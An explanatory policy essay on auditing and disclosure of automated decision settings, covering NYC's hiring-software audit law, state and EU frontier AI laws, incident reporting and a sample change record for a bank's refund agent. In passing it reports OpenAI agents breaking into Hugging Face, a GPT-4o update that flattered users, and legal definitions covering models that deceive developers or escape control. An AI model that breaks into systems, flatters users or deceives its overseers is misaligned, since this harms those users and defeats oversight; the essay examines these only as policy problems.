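New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, combines disclosure with outside audits. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must have it independently audited every year, publish the results by sex and race, and tell applicants about the software. The main result is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

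The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. An employer that gives the software 45% of the weight and an interview 55% can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, while a competitor that uses the same software but reverses the weights has to publish an audit.

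*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, searching as job applicants would, checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The paper does not conclude that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software is exempt. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up question, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

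The audits that employers did publish were favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That choice could make financial sense, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

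The audits can also fail to reflect the employer's decision threshold. When a tool scores applicants, the city's rules base the impact ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever score the employer requires. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, and their averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The impact ratio at the median is 0.85, which looks acceptable. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.66.

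Auditors have a good deal of freedom too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors may also leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they say so.

The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review by the state comptroller, who found that the responsible agency had examined 32 published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

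The city could fix much of what is wrong with the law by requiring every large employer that scores applicants with software to publish either an audit or a signed statement of why it is exempt. Publishing neither would then be a violation that anyone could spot. An employer could still give a false reason, but the reason would be on record.

Auditors may also be lenient because they want their clients to hire them again. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard. The experiment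 doesn't show which change was most important, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI system, but AI auditors have the same incentive when their clients choose and pay them.

### What the new AI laws reach

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has a voluntary code that helps developers comply with its AI Act.

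| Law or code | Start | Serious incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report within 15 days | Company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Report within 72 hours | No audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Report within 72 hours | Annual independent audit |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

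Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it much harder to change release thresholds quietly. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Allowing similar redactions could address much of the worry that disclosure would help fraudsters.

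The company still chooses its own thresholds. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the law as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Illinois also requires an audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still hires the auditor, so the problem that Duflo and colleagues found may remain. The audits also check companies against their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that loosened a threshold and then met the looser one would therefore pass.

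New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will have broad power to make and enforce rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use its experience with bank models to ask for more informative disclosures. But the maximum fine for a first violation is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the strictest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut this maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

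The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a stated risk appetite. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to define *risk acceptance criteria* for severe dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must set measurable risk levels, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Each company chooses its own levels but has to defend them to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared in July 2025.

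None of the three state laws covers the thresholds and defaults of ordinary products. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Scam advertisements may cost their victims far more than $1 billion in total, but that total comes from many separate frauds. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act's focus on catastrophes with other state laws about bias and consumer deception. If a bank builds a refund agent on one of the covered models, these laws apply to the model's developer but not to the bank's refund limit.

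The EU code also covers only the most capable models. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which come closer to ordinary settings. Under these rules, the provider must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable and tell its business customers how accurate the system is. But the provider doesn't have to publish the threshold or explain who bears each kind of error, and the act's list of high-risk uses leaves out software for detecting financial fraud.

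### Incident reports and whistleblowers

An incident report can show that a setting is dangerous, but usually only after someone has been harmed. It can also be misleading if one kind of error is easier to notice than another, as with Tesla's needless braking.

The definition of an incident determines how much outsiders learn. California's law covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported injured, so the break-in would probably count only if the agents had used such deception. A broader definition that included escapes from a testing environment would produce more reports, many of them trivial, but it would provide warnings while the damage was still small. The public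 will see little of what companies report, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and Illinois will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2029.

Whistleblowers can reveal a choice before it causes harm and explain the reasons for it. California forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities, or a manager with power over the matter, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Illinois requires monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and quarterly reports to officers and directors who are not implicated in it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, while the Illinois and New York laws rule out private lawsuits.

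These protections have the same narrow scope as the rest of the laws. An employee who thought a fraud threshold was too lenient, or that a chatbot flattered its users, would usually have to rely on other laws. Protection also doesn't help if nobody realizes anything is wrong. The JPMorgan staff who pushed for the new VaR model, for example, seem to have believed in it.

Managers can also try to find out who complained. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. This is probably the clearest example of personal accountability strengthening another safeguard, in this case whistleblowing.

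### A record of one change

No law requires companies to explain ordinary settings, so they would have to start by keeping their own record. One page is enough for most changes. In the example below, an invented bank's AI agent decides on refunds of disputed fees up to $100, and staff decide on larger ones. The head of customer service wants to raise the limit to $250.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
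| Setting | Largest disputed fee that the agent may decide on without staff |
| Old and new value | $100 before. Now $250, but staff check every refusal above $100 |
| Who asked, and why | Head of customer service, to end a six-day wait for decisions |
| Requests affected | 3,000 a month, averaging $160. About 2,400 are justified and 600 are not |
| Who bears each error | The bank pays for wrong refunds. Customers pay for wrong refusals |
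| Trial of both versions | For a month the agent and the staff decided separately on every request, and only the staff's decisions took effect. A separate team reviewed all disagreements and 300 agreements |
| Effect on the bank's finances | Gain of about $5,300 a month |
| Rejected alternative | Agent decides alone. The bank would gain $42,600 a month, but 72 more customers a month would wrongly lose their money |
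| Related limits | The agent could grant each customer three refunds a month, worth at most $300. Three could now be worth $750, so the new cap is $300 in total |
| Signed by | Head of retail banking, who answers for refund losses and for complaints |
| Next review | In three months, or at once if unjustified requests exceed 900 a month |

The error and cost figures go underneath. The bank estimates that a decision costs $12 when staff make it and $1 when the agent does.

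| Each month | Staff decide (old) | Agent decides alone (rejected) | Agent decides, staff check refusals (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 18, costing the bank $2,880 | 30, costing the bank $4,800 | 47, costing the bank $7,520 |
| Wrong refusals | 96, costing customers $15,360 | 168, costing customers $26,880 | 7, costing customers $1,120 |
| Cost of making decisions | $36,000 | $3,000 | $11,856 |

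Letting the agent decide alone would have been an easy choice if the bank had looked only at its own finances, but $11,520 of the $42,600 gain is money the bank would have kept by wrongly refusing more customers. With this record, the head of retail banking can still choose that version over the fairer one, but anyone who does so has to sign a page stating what customers will lose.

The record should also make clear which figures are uncertain. The agent wrongly granted 5% of the unjustified requests in the trial, but with only 600 of them, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.5% and 7%. The figures for the new version are estimates that assume staff are as accurate on the requests the agent refuses as on others, though the refused requests may be harder to judge. The trial also couldn't show how dishonest customers will behave once they discover the new limit, so a rise in unjustified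 requests triggers an early review.

Such records could easily become a formality. Staff who expect nobody to read a form will copy the last one, and an official reviewer may not notice, as the city's check of 32 hiring audits suggests. To reduce this risk, the bank should require a record only for changes that noticeably affect errors or move losses from one group to another. At each review, somebody should compare the forecast with the results. If the forecast was 47 wrong refunds a month and the bank made 120, the person who signed the record should explain the difference.

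Auditors can also start from the software's own logs, pick changes and ask for the record of each. If a tenth of the changes have no record, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. This check takes a few hours, and its result doesn't depend on how well the records are written.

### Would any of this have worked?

The table gives a judgment on whether each practice, had it applied to the company at the time, would have exposed four earlier choices before they caused harm: JPMorgan's new VaR model, Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at 95% certainty of fraud, the one-second braking delay in Uber's test cars, and OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

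| Practice | JPMorgan | Meta | Uber | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published settings and errors | Probably, if immediate | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Common tests | Probably | Yes | Yes | Only with a test for flattery |
| Floors | No, but less reward for a low figure | No, but could limit the harm | No, but could limit the harm | No |
| Named managers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outside audits | Probably too late | Probably | Probably | Too slow |
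| Incident reports | No | Partly | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Change record | Yes | Only to insiders | Probably | Partly |

A change record would have helped most at JPMorgan. Whoever filled it in would have had to write that VaR had halved while the positions and the $95 million limit had stayed the same. A common test might also have exposed the model. If banks' VaR figures for such positions varied as much as the capital requirements in the Basel Committee's tests, a model that reported half the average would be about two standard deviations below it. But banks disagree more about complex credit positions, so JPMorgan's model might not have stood out. Incident reports would not have helped, because the regulator received notice of the breach and did nothing.

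Senior managers at Meta already knew the main trade-off, so they would have learned little from an internal record. Outsiders needed the information but got it only when Reuters obtained internal documents. Published error rates or a common test could have shown them much earlier how many likely scammers Meta was allowing to advertise.

Uber's earlier incidents could have made the braking delay look sensible, since in most of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. A track test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would have made it look less sensible, as would a requirement to record evidence that the human operator could take over during the delay.

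The GPT-4o update is the hardest case. OpenAI could have completed a change record showing favorable trial results and little sign of trouble. The entry on who bears each error might have prompted someone to ask about users whom flattery could harm, but only if that person already thought of flattery as an error. Someone writing a common test would have needed the same foresight, though anyone can write one now that OpenAI has published what went wrong.
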